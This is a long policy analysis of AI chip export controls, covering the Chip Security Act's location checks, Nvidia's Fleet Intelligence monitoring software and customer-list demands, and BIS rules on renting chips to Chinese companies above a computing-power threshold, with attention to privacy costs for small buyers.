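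The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a US research organisation, replied that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already worked on H100s. It also objected to the demand for global validation, arguing that nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Independent experts had earlier told Reuters that the technology was available.

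Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia takes the same view in private. He told MIT Technology Review (12 November 2026) that the company's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview and notes that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster admits that the company never put this in writing, and he has an interest in the bill's success. But his account has since become easier to believe, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony that the company had already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

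The industry's better argument is that the checks may be unreliable. If a million chips abroad are each checked once a month, and the check works correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, about 1,000 chips will fail every month without any wrongdoing. A cloud company has staff who can explain a failure to BIS, but someone with four chips could face an investigation by a foreign government.

Starting with large operators would ease both problems. Commerce could first require pings from sites with thousands of chips, measure how often honest owners fail the check, and then decide whether to require pings from smaller owners. This would meet the demand for validation and cover most of the chips. But smugglers who buy in small lots would escape the pings for a time.

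### From location to workloads

The trade groups also fear that location checks will grow into workload monitoring. Once every chip has a secure channel to an official server, adding another measurement takes little extra work. The 2025 bill gave them good reason to worry, because it would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to alter illegally acquired chips, and to impose any additional mechanism it judged appropriate.

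The June 2026 amendment no longer mentions workload verification, and Commerce may decline to impose stronger mechanisms. These changes make monitoring less likely but do not rule it out. Commerce could still study any method it thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. The first assessment would also cover ways to detect illegal access to a chip, which a location check cannot do.

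This gap will probably create pressure to collect more information. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre while the chips stay where their licence says, so every ping would succeed. Officials who want to stop such rentals need to know who the customer is, and if they distrust the answer, they may ask what the customer is running. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, already targets remote access by Chinese AI companies, according to Faisal. Know-your-customer checks by the cloud provider would reveal less than a monitor on the chip, and they would not affect anyone who uses only their own hardware.

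The Action Fund argues that adding location would take little work because chips already transmit telemetry about temperature and power use. This unintentionally supports the critics, because power use shows when a chip is busy and how hard it is working. If location travelled in the same stream, the recipient could learn much more than where the chip is. A separate channel that carried only the signed reply would cost a little more, but any later expansion of the data sent would be visible.

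The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports the bill, and its stronger reply is that the bill does not mandate a particular technology. Sites without an internet connection, for example, could use on-site audits. A government or company with secret work could do the same if the Commerce Department allowed it.

### The clause on kill switches

Besides tracking chips, Foster originally wanted rules to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported before the bill was introduced. A government with that power could turn off a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the controls could do the same.

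Since July 2025 the bill has included a clause to reassure buyers. Under the clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The U.S. House amendment adds that Commerce need not require physical changes to the hardware for location checks.

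The clause is weaker than it sounds because it says only that the Act does not *direct* Commerce to require a kill switch, and does not forbid Commerce from requiring one. The amendment also preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export-control law. The July 2025 draft ruled out any instruction to "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but the 2026 text rules out only instructions that would "meaningfully undermine" it. A sentence stating that Commerce may not require remote disabling or workload monitoring under this Act would protect owners better, and Congress would lose nothing by adding it if it has no plans for such requirements.

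### Chips in other countries

A government may object on data-sovereignty grounds to any foreign authority tracking computers on its territory, however little the checks reveal. The chips may belong to its own ministries or banks, and the landmark servers would be under US authority. China has already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, and other countries could ask why they should trust a signal they cannot inspect.

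The objection is also legal, because some countries require certain data to stay within their borders and the GDPR restricts what companies may do with personal data. A Portuguese dealer could not use an American statute alone to justify sending a researcher's name and chip numbers to Commerce, because the statute is not EU or Portuguese law. The dealer would have less difficulty with a corporate customer, whose details the GDPR mostly does not protect.

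The June amendment directs the Commerce Department to explain how its rule would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to be flexible where those laws require it. An on-site audit could avoid sending a stream of data abroad. Alternatively, a server inside the country could run the timing check and send the US government only a yes-or-no result for each chip.

A local server would satisfy many governments, but it could endanger people living under an oppressive one. If the law required the server's records to stay in the country, the police there could seize a list of which chips had responded and roughly where they were. Matching that list with an importer's invoices would identify the owners. The server could prevent this by deleting each reading once it had sent its answer. If the host government insisted on keeping the readings, small owners would be safer with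 no pings.

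## Nvidia's monitoring software and China's backdoor accusation

Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act, but Nvidia has already said it will require some foreign customers to use software that can verify where their chips are. Sixteen months earlier, the company was defending itself in China against the accusation that its chips could secretly do something similar.

### The dispute over the H20

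The H20 is a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia said Washington would let it resume sales of the chip. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US legislators for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

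Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors (hidden ways into a system), kill switches or spyware. It also responded to some pundits and policymakers in Washington who had suggested kill switches as a way to limit misuse (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It said these would give hackers a way in, and that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

China's summons of Nvidia is not evidence that the H20 has a backdoor. China had a commercial reason to make buyers nervous, since it wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and Nvidia had an obvious reason to deny the accusation. Buyers could not easily check for a backdoor themselves, because they cannot inspect all of a chip's circuits and firmware. The American tracking proposals made the accusation easier to believe even though none of them was law, so proposals like these can reduce trust in a chipmaker before it has tracked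 anyone.

### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, which it later named Fleet Intelligence. It called the software "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia presented the software as a maintenance tool for finding overheating chips, saving power and spotting failing parts. It made the full release in May 2026, free of charge, and did not mention smuggling in either announcement.

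That changed in November 2026, when Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "non-US Neocloud providers", a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress to answer questions about chips reaching China. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg saw the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

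The December statement and the November requirement do not strictly contradict each other, because Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install and can see running, whereas China had alleged hidden functions in the chip. But the program is no longer really optional for a neocloud that has to install it to get chips. The change took less than a year and needed no legislation, so no parliament debated it and nobody outside Nvidia had a formal chance to object.

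### What the software collects

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams readings to a service that Nvidia runs, and the operator sees the results on a web dashboard. According to Nvidia's page for the agent, the readings cover the chips' power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation (how busy they are). They also cover the server's disk and network use, and its containers, the packages in which cloud customers often run their programs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps this data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period.

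Nvidia says that the agent collects only data about the machines and their state. Nothing in its description suggests that the agent reads models or users' files, but a year of utilisation readings can still reveal a great deal about a customer's work. Suppose that a neocloud has 1,000 H100s, and its dashboard shows 700 of them working hard for 21 days without a break. That is probably a training run. With the speed and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100, its size would be:

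700 chips × 1,814,400 seconds × 2.97 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ operations

Anyone who also knows which customer rented the 700 chips can make a fair estimate of the computing power used for that customer's next model. Fleet Intelligence therefore collects a rough record of workloads as well as the location record that export control needs. Confirming that a chip is in Malaysia does not require the workload record.

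Nvidia could reduce the problem by letting neoclouds send only a serial number, a signed reply and a location. It calls the data "customer managed and customizable", so operators may already be able to turn some readings off. Nvidia has not said which readings a neocloud must leave on to meet the requirement.

### How the software identifies a chip

Fleet Intelligence establishes a chip's identity through attestation. As Nvidia explains in its May post, the agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with those expected from an unaltered chip and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or when the operator requests it.

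A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not where the chip is. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. The operator assigns each server to a zone, so a zone labelled "Singapore" shows only where the operator says the servers are. TechSpot reported that the software could show the chips' physical location, but did not explain how much of this information came from the operator.

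EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence also estimates location from communication delays, as the pings in the Chip Security Act would. Nvidia's user guide doesn't describe this test, so it is unclear how the test works or whether every operator already has it.

A dishonest operator could pass an identity check and a timing check if they ran separately. A server in Singapore could answer the timing check immediately and forward the attestation request to chips in Shenzhen, which would send back a genuine signature. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to measure how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats a warning from Tech Times that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted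 location.

### Which chips it supports

The service supports three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That leaves out the H100, H200 and H20, which are all Hopper chips. An operator could enrol the H200s that Washington now licenses for China, but the service could not confirm cryptographically that they were the chips on the licence. Because Nvidia has published the agent's code, the operator could also run an altered copy that sent false readings. Location prototypes have reportedly worked on H100s, so the obstacle may be Nvidia's software rather than the chip.

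Fleet Intelligence does not cover consumer chips. Nvidia says it currently covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, including other makers' chips, so this is about half a per cent of the total. The service is far from a world registry, but it could grow quickly if every foreign neocloud were required to use it.

### How it serves audits

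BIS checks whether exported chips are where their licences allow. According to Nvidia's November announcement, Fleet Intelligence lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for these audits. The operator can download its inventory as a spreadsheet and produce a report with the latest integrity results. An auditor could compare the inventory with export records and ask about any missing chips.

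The comparison works only if the auditor already knows what the operator bought. A chip that the operator never enrolled doesn't appear on the dashboard, and one that stops reporting may be broken, switched off or on its way to China. Nvidia's sales records don't always show what the operator bought, because the chips often pass through server makers and other companies before they reach a data centre. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators this chain was hard to follow.

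Inspectors will still have to visit data centres, because monitoring software cannot detect an operator's reluctance to show its equipment. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. According to Mollman, Huang testified that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment, although he said he did not believe that it had diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment, and those visits would also catch chips that an operator had left off the monitoring system.

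Resale is another weak point. Nvidia can refuse to supply a neocloud that rejects the software, but it has no obvious way to require the software of a company that buys the same chips second-hand. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips reached the resale market in November, after new US rules made it harder to rent them to Chinese companies. A law can bind later owners, as the Chip Security Act would.

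### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must start using Fleet Intelligence, which chip generations the requirement covers, or what will happen to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has also not said whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

The lack of a stated penalty matters most to small companies. If Nvidia only refuses future sales, a neocloud content with its current chips could ignore the requirement. If Nvidia also withdraws software updates or technical support, the neocloud would soon have to comply. Customers also need to know about data sharing before they sign a contract. A permanent feed to BIS would amount to a government registry hosted by a private company, whereas an audit is limited in purpose and duration.

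### Who has to use it

The duty depends on where a company is based and what business it is in. The announcement sets no minimum number of chips. Its effect on some hypothetical holders would be as follows:

| Holder | Required to use Fleet Intelligence? |
|---|---|
| Estonian neocloud with 64 chips | Yes |
| US neocloud with 100,000 chips at home | No |
| The same US company's data centre in Malaysia | Unclear, but probably not |
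| Brazilian oil company with 20,000 chips for its own use | No |
| Researcher in Lisbon with four H100s for their own use | No |
| The same researcher, renting the chips out overnight | Probably not, unless renting is their main business |

The researcher with four H100s is better off under this rule than under the Chip Security Act, which would cover the researcher as soon as they imported the chips. But among companies, whether the rule applies has little to do with size. The oil company could lose 20,000 chips to smugglers and sends Nvidia nothing, while the Estonian neocloud could lose at most 64 and has to send readings about all of them.

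Nvidia's choice to leave out American companies makes more sense for preventing diversion than for monitoring computing power. US officials worry about Chinese companies acquiring or renting chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. A large American neocloud could still break the rules, but it answers directly to US courts, and BIS can enforce the rules against it without Nvidia's help. A treaty body that wanted to know who could train a very large model would have to start with the American companies that Nvidia leaves out.

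A size threshold would spare the Estonian company without weakening enforcement much. Nvidia could, for instance, exempt neoclouds with fewer than 500 chips. It would have to count companies with the same owner together, since a smuggler could otherwise set up ten neoclouds with 499 chips each. To apply that rule, someone would have to compare the companies' ownership papers. Nvidia could do this more easily than most sellers because it already examines its cloud partners before it supplies them.

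The announcement as written would also require a Chinese neocloud that buys licensed H200s to run American monitoring software, because it is a "non-US Neocloud provider". The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking in the H20 is unlikely to welcome that. If Nvidia makes an exception for China, the requirement will not cover the country that US officials worry about most. If it does not, Chinese officials will have a new reason to tell companies to buy elsewhere.

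### The demand for customer lists

Fleet Intelligence identifies chips and their operators, but not the people who rent the chips. Nvidia has reportedly started requiring neoclouds to hand over a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. It can also reportedly take chips back if the data centre runs late. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the original report by the technology news outlet The Information, which is apparently *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*.

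Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so the claim rests on one outlet's reporting. It is plausible, because Nvidia and its sellers have also set limits on Chinese customers that nobody could apply without such information. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes one of these limits. By late November, some sellers had gone further and refused to supply any neocloud that rented capacity to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's reporting in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

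A total ban is much worse for small customers than a 49 per cent cap. To stay under the cap, a neocloud with 1,000 chips has to know roughly who rents the largest blocks, and it can ignore a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. Under a total ban, the neocloud could lose its chip supply by renting to that student, so it has a reason to check everyone's nationality and employer, or to turn away anybody who looks Chinese. The US rule on remote access, which came after Nvidia's cap but before the reports of a total ban, applies only above a set volume. Sellers that respond to the rule with a total ban remove the allowance for smaller volumes.

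A list drawn up before the chips arrive will mostly contain large customers that have reserved capacity, since nobody knows yet who will rent a single chip later. But the list is very sensitive for the companies on it, because it shows which AI developers plan to expand, by how much and with which supplier. If a freelancer is on it, the GDPR would probably protect their entry, and a European neocloud would need a legal basis for sending that entry to California.

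Nvidia has a commercial interest in such plans because it runs its own cloud service, with hundreds of thousands of chips, and finances neoclouds. A neocloud that gives Nvidia its customer list is sharing it with its supplier, to some extent its competitor, and possibly its backer. Nvidia could also combine the list with data from Fleet Intelligence to see which neoclouds had idle chips and weak demand, and so had the least leverage to negotiate prices. There is no evidence that Nvidia has used the information in this way.

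### One company under American law

Members of an international registry could argue about its rules, but Nvidia's records belong to a company headquartered in California, and the US government can obtain them in several ways. A court can order the company to produce documents it controls. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US law on access to electronic data, a cloud provider generally cannot refuse a valid order on the grounds that the data is stored abroad.

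Congress can also demand records from Nvidia. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the inquiry, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same day, the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case he failed to appear. The committee could subpoena Nvidia too, and in a smuggling inquiry it might well ask for data on foreign customers who had done nothing wrong.

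The government may not need to compel Nvidia to share information, since Huang promised senators that the company would share what it learns about possible diversion. He told Senator Elizabeth Warren that, to his knowledge, no law-enforcement body had asked Nvidia to preserve or turn over records, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. But Nvidia is setting up a national-security team of former officials, whose work will include dealing with the intelligence community. Foreign customers have little protection if that team shares information voluntarily. Even if Nvidia insists on a court order every time, a ministry in Jakarta that rents chips from a local neocloud has no way to confirm it.

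Host governments can get the records even more easily, because the operator is on their territory. The police could order a local neocloud to log in and download its inventory, with each server's location and a year of readings, without asking Nvidia, which might not know. If an opposition newspaper rented a few of those servers, the police could combine the readings with the neocloud's billing records to see when the newspaper was using them. The operator can limit the damage by setting a shorter retention period, unless the authorities forbid it.

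Governments could also make conflicting demands. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If a Chinese neocloud's readings were already on Nvidia's servers in the United States, Nvidia might be able to hand them over under an American order without breaking that law, but China could then stop other neoclouds from sending theirs.

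### Whether buyers can refuse

A customer who dislikes the terms could buy from another chipmaker, such as AMD, but a neocloud's customers often want Nvidia chips because they have written their software for them. The neocloud may also depend on Nvidia's financial backing. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for this part of the industry. Faisal puts Nvidia's potential commitments to buy from neoclouds at up to $32 billion, and these take effect only if Nvidia approves of the operator's progress.

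Nvidia may be losing leverage over its buyers, which would weaken any tracking rule it enforces by withholding chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month, to $7.19 an hour. Neoclouds that can choose between sellers and buy second-hand chips can bargain over what they disclose. That would help honest companies protect their customers, but smugglers could also exploit it.

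### Nvidia's answers

Nvidia responds to the charge that it is spying on its customers by saying that the agent is read-only and cannot change how a server is set up. Customers can read the agent's source code and save a sample of what it sends, so a neocloud can check that it sends no prompts or model files. This is an advantage over the H20 dispute, in which buyers had only Nvidia's word. However, customers cannot check what Nvidia does with the data afterwards, and publishing the agent's code does not let them inspect the chip's firmware.

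Some operators use the software by choice. Lambda, an American cloud company, tested it early, and its chief scientific officer praised its warnings of failing hardware. Operators are more likely to accept a tool that saves them money than a tracker that does nothing for them. However, an operator who wants early warning of a broken fan should be able to get it without also agreeing to audits.

Sellers seem willing to use the software. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. He was more worried that the new US export rules could result in "vilifying an entire region". His customers, who have already passed background checks, may find it fair to accept a software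 agent in exchange for faster deliveries, but their own customers were not asked.

For oversight, Nvidia points to a new board committee and a new chief compliance officer. It says the committee supervises national-security policy, export compliance and trade risk. These are duties to the US government and shareholders, and they would do little to help a tenant in Kuala Lumpur whose data had leaked.

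The best argument for leaving the records with Nvidia is that BIS would otherwise collect them itself. If Nvidia holds them, officials have to ask for data, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to resist broad requests because foreign customers may leave if it doesn't. Nvidia could make this protection more credible by publishing how many requests it receives from each government and how many it refuses, as large cloud companies already do for customer data.

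## US export rules that begin at a set volume of computing power

Nvidia's software requirement applies to a foreign neocloud however few chips it has, but US export officials have twice written rules that don't apply below a fixed total of TPP. BIS dropped one, the AI Diffusion Rule, before exporters had to comply with it. The other has restricted renting AI chips to Chinese companies since 19 November 2026.

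### An allowance for small orders

The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country. BIS reasoned that developers need large clusters to train the most advanced models, so it could influence who trained them by controlling where the clusters went. Small orders mattered little to that aim. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three new exceptions to the licence requirement, including one for small orders.

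Under that exception, a buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau could reportedly receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. In H100s, that is:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700

The researcher with four H100s would have used about a quarter of 1 per cent of the allowance.

The White House said at the time that most chip orders were below the limit. That could be true even if most chips still needed a licence, because one order for 100,000 chips includes as many chips as a thousand orders for 100. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told BIS that it was "simply incorrect" to claim the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected, and complained that BIS had not formally consulted the industry. SIA's members earn a lot from very large orders, so an exemption for small ones would not have reassured them.

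The allowance capped a buyer's orders each year but not its total over several years, so a company that ordered the maximum for three years would have had about 5,100 H100s. A smuggler could also have ordered through several front companies. A smuggler would have needed about 176 of them, each ordering the maximum for a year, to collect the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in smuggling allegations. If an H100 costs $30,000, each company's order would be worth about $50 million, which a seller should notice. But ten front companies could have acquired 17,000 chips in a year, enough for a serious AI developer.

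Gaming chips had separate exceptions. Since 2023, BIS had let exporters ship some powerful chips without a licence if the maker had neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule kept these exceptions in a revised form, so a gaming card above the export threshold did not have to count towards anyone's yearly allowance.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. There is therefore no evidence of how well the allowance would have worked, or whether smugglers would have split their orders to stay within it.

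In early 2026 the press reported that the Commerce Department had drafted another plan for worldwide licensing, with requirements that depended on the size of the order. The department withdrew the draft before it became a rule. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a university could have bought 20 chips without applying for a licence. If every order needs a licence, officials have the university's name on file, even if they scrutinise small orders lightly and approve this one in a day.

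### Renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually still rent one abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed this position in 2014.

The new rule closes much of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI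 chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran, Libya and Sudan.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), also a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP. If a data centre starts renting more computing power than that to companies from the listed countries after the chips are sold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

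Data centres that provided this much computing power before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. It issued the rule before seeking comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027, so operators have to start sorting their customers before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

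### What 12 million TPP can do

In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. At full load, those chips draw about 530 kilowatts, around a twentieth of the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. An outsider is therefore unlikely to notice a breach, so BIS has to rely on what operators know about their customers.

Whether 758 chips is a lot depends on what BIS wants to prevent. The threshold looks strict if the aim is to prevent runs of 10²⁶ operations, since 758 H100s would need about 14 years for one at the speed and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do 8-bit arithmetic as fast as H100s. A customer with 757 chips could do the same run in about five months without exceeding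 the threshold. V3 is now an old model, but the example suggests that a much higher threshold would leave out customers BIS has good reason to worry about.

### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta, each site provides 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold. If the two sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

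The definition is open to dispute because almost all of a cloud company's data centres share some network. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate computing systems. This would help an operator count those customers' use, but it would also put them all in one place, where a spy agency or the local police could watch them more easily.

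The rule does not add up rentals from unrelated operators. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies, for a total of 7,000, over nine times the threshold, while each rental stayed below it. Training one model across all ten groups of chips would be inefficient. Running a chatbot would be much easier, because each group can answer different users' questions independently. To detect this, BIS would have to compare the ten companies' customer lists, just as it would have to compare dealers' records to find split purchases. A shared list of cloud customers would reveal far more than a chip registry, and would be justified only if this kind of evasion were common.

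### Fewer chips each year

A threshold in TPP covers smaller and smaller installations as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, two generations of product names and one of chip design after the H100, scores about 36,000, so only 333 of them fit below the threshold. The last three rows of this table are for hypothetical future chips:

| TPP per chip | Most chips below 12 million TPP | Full racks of 72 chips |
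|---|---|---|
| 15,832 (H100) | 757 | 10 |
| 36,000 | 333 | 4 |
| 72,000 | 166 | 2 |
| 144,000 | 83 | 1 |
| 360,000 | 33 | None |

In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, exceeded the performance level at which the United States restricted computer exports to some countries. Apple used this in its advertising. The government had already raised its limits several times in the 1990s and soon raised them again.

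BIS could raise the AI threshold too, but raising it in line with chip speeds would allow Chinese companies to rent more computing power every year. Twelve million TPP is the same amount of computing power whether it comes from 757 chips or 33, so a Chinese developer's access to it is no less of a concern when fewer chips are needed. However, as chips get faster, a fixed threshold affects more operators and customers. BIS could deal with the two problems separately by keeping the licence threshold fixed and setting another, rising limit below which operators need not identify a customer.

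### Whether small customers are spared

The rule spares small data centres. An operator with 757 or fewer H100s and no links to other sites cannot exceed the threshold, even if all its customers are Chinese. The Estonian neocloud with 64 chips would have to run Nvidia's monitoring software, but it does not need to count its Chinese customers for this rule.

Small customers of a large data centre can together exceed the threshold, because it applies to their combined computing power. If 800 Chinese start-ups each rent one H100 from the same operator, together they use 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so the threshold could arguably be read as a limit for each customer. A cautious operator will use the combined total, so it must know which customers to count, and it cannot tell this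 from the size of a rental.

In principle, an operator does not have to check everyone. It stays within the threshold as long as:

TPP rented by known customers from listed countries + TPP rented by unchecked customers ≤ 12,000,000

Suppose 40 large customers rent 9,400 of the 10,000 H100s in a data centre, and 1,500 small customers share the other 600. If the operator establishes that none of the 40 is from a listed country, it doesn't need to check the small customers, because 600 H100s are below the threshold whoever uses them. If one of the 40 is a Chinese company with 200 chips, customers from listed countries could be using up to 800. The operator must then check small customers until it has cleared those using at least 43 chips, which might mean checking a few dozen people.

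Faster chips reduce this margin. If the operator replaced every H100 with a chip rated at 36,000 TPP and its customers kept the same number of chips, the 600 unchecked chips would total 21.6 million TPP. The operator would then have to clear 267 of them even if it had no large Chinese customer. A student who rented one chip anonymously before the upgrade might have to prove their identity afterward.

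It is uncertain whether BIS would accept this method. According to its summary of the rule, data centres must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who directly and indirectly owns them. US export law also treats anyone who deliberately avoids learning the facts as knowing them. BIS could protect many small customers by confirming that an operator need not check them when their combined use is too small to matter.

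Without that assurance, companies have good reason to check more people than the threshold requires, or to stop serving some of them. In *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Morales (2026) reported that Nvidia had told customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients. Nvidia has also reportedly demanded its buyers' customer lists, and an exporter that needs to know who will use its chips now has a legal reason to ask for such lists.

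### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to run its product recommendations. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

This exemption may reduce customers' privacy because it depends on what they run, while the rest of the rule requires an operator to know who they are and how much computing power they rent. The same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. An operator could accept a customer's signed statement, which would reveal very little but would be easy to falsify. If officials wanted better evidence, the operator would have to monitor workloads in some way.

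The exemption benefits large companies most, since few small customers rent chips for commercial recommender systems. A Chinese university department that trains a model to read medical scans gets no exemption, and the chips it rents count towards its provider's total. BIS could add more exempt uses, but each would give operators another reason to ask customers what they are using the chips for. For small customers, an exemption based on quantity protects privacy much better, because nobody has to look at their work.

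### No small-order allowance in five countries

The same rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The rule's summary lists an exception for companies headquartered in the US but none for small orders. These companies must file monthly reports instead (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

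An American company can send 100,000 H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but an exporter needs a licence to send four to a researcher in São Paulo. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the industry attacked as far too broad, included an allowance that would have covered the researcher's order. BIS could bring back a smaller version of that allowance. A limit of 16 chips a year per buyer would cover most individual researchers, and a smuggler would need more than 60 buyers to collect 1,000 chips in a year.

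The first effects reached honest small buyers as well as smugglers. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, relayed a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to the four Asian countries, so all buyers there have to wait.

The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. These powers could be useful against a government that protects smugglers, but a future administration could also use them to pressure a country in an unrelated trade dispute. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the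 National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

### Earlier plans to identify cloud customers

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies establish who their customers are, as banks have long had to do to make money laundering harder. The US government would work with the industry to set a threshold of computing power that covers the development of the most advanced models but spares other developers, and would adjust it over time. Above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

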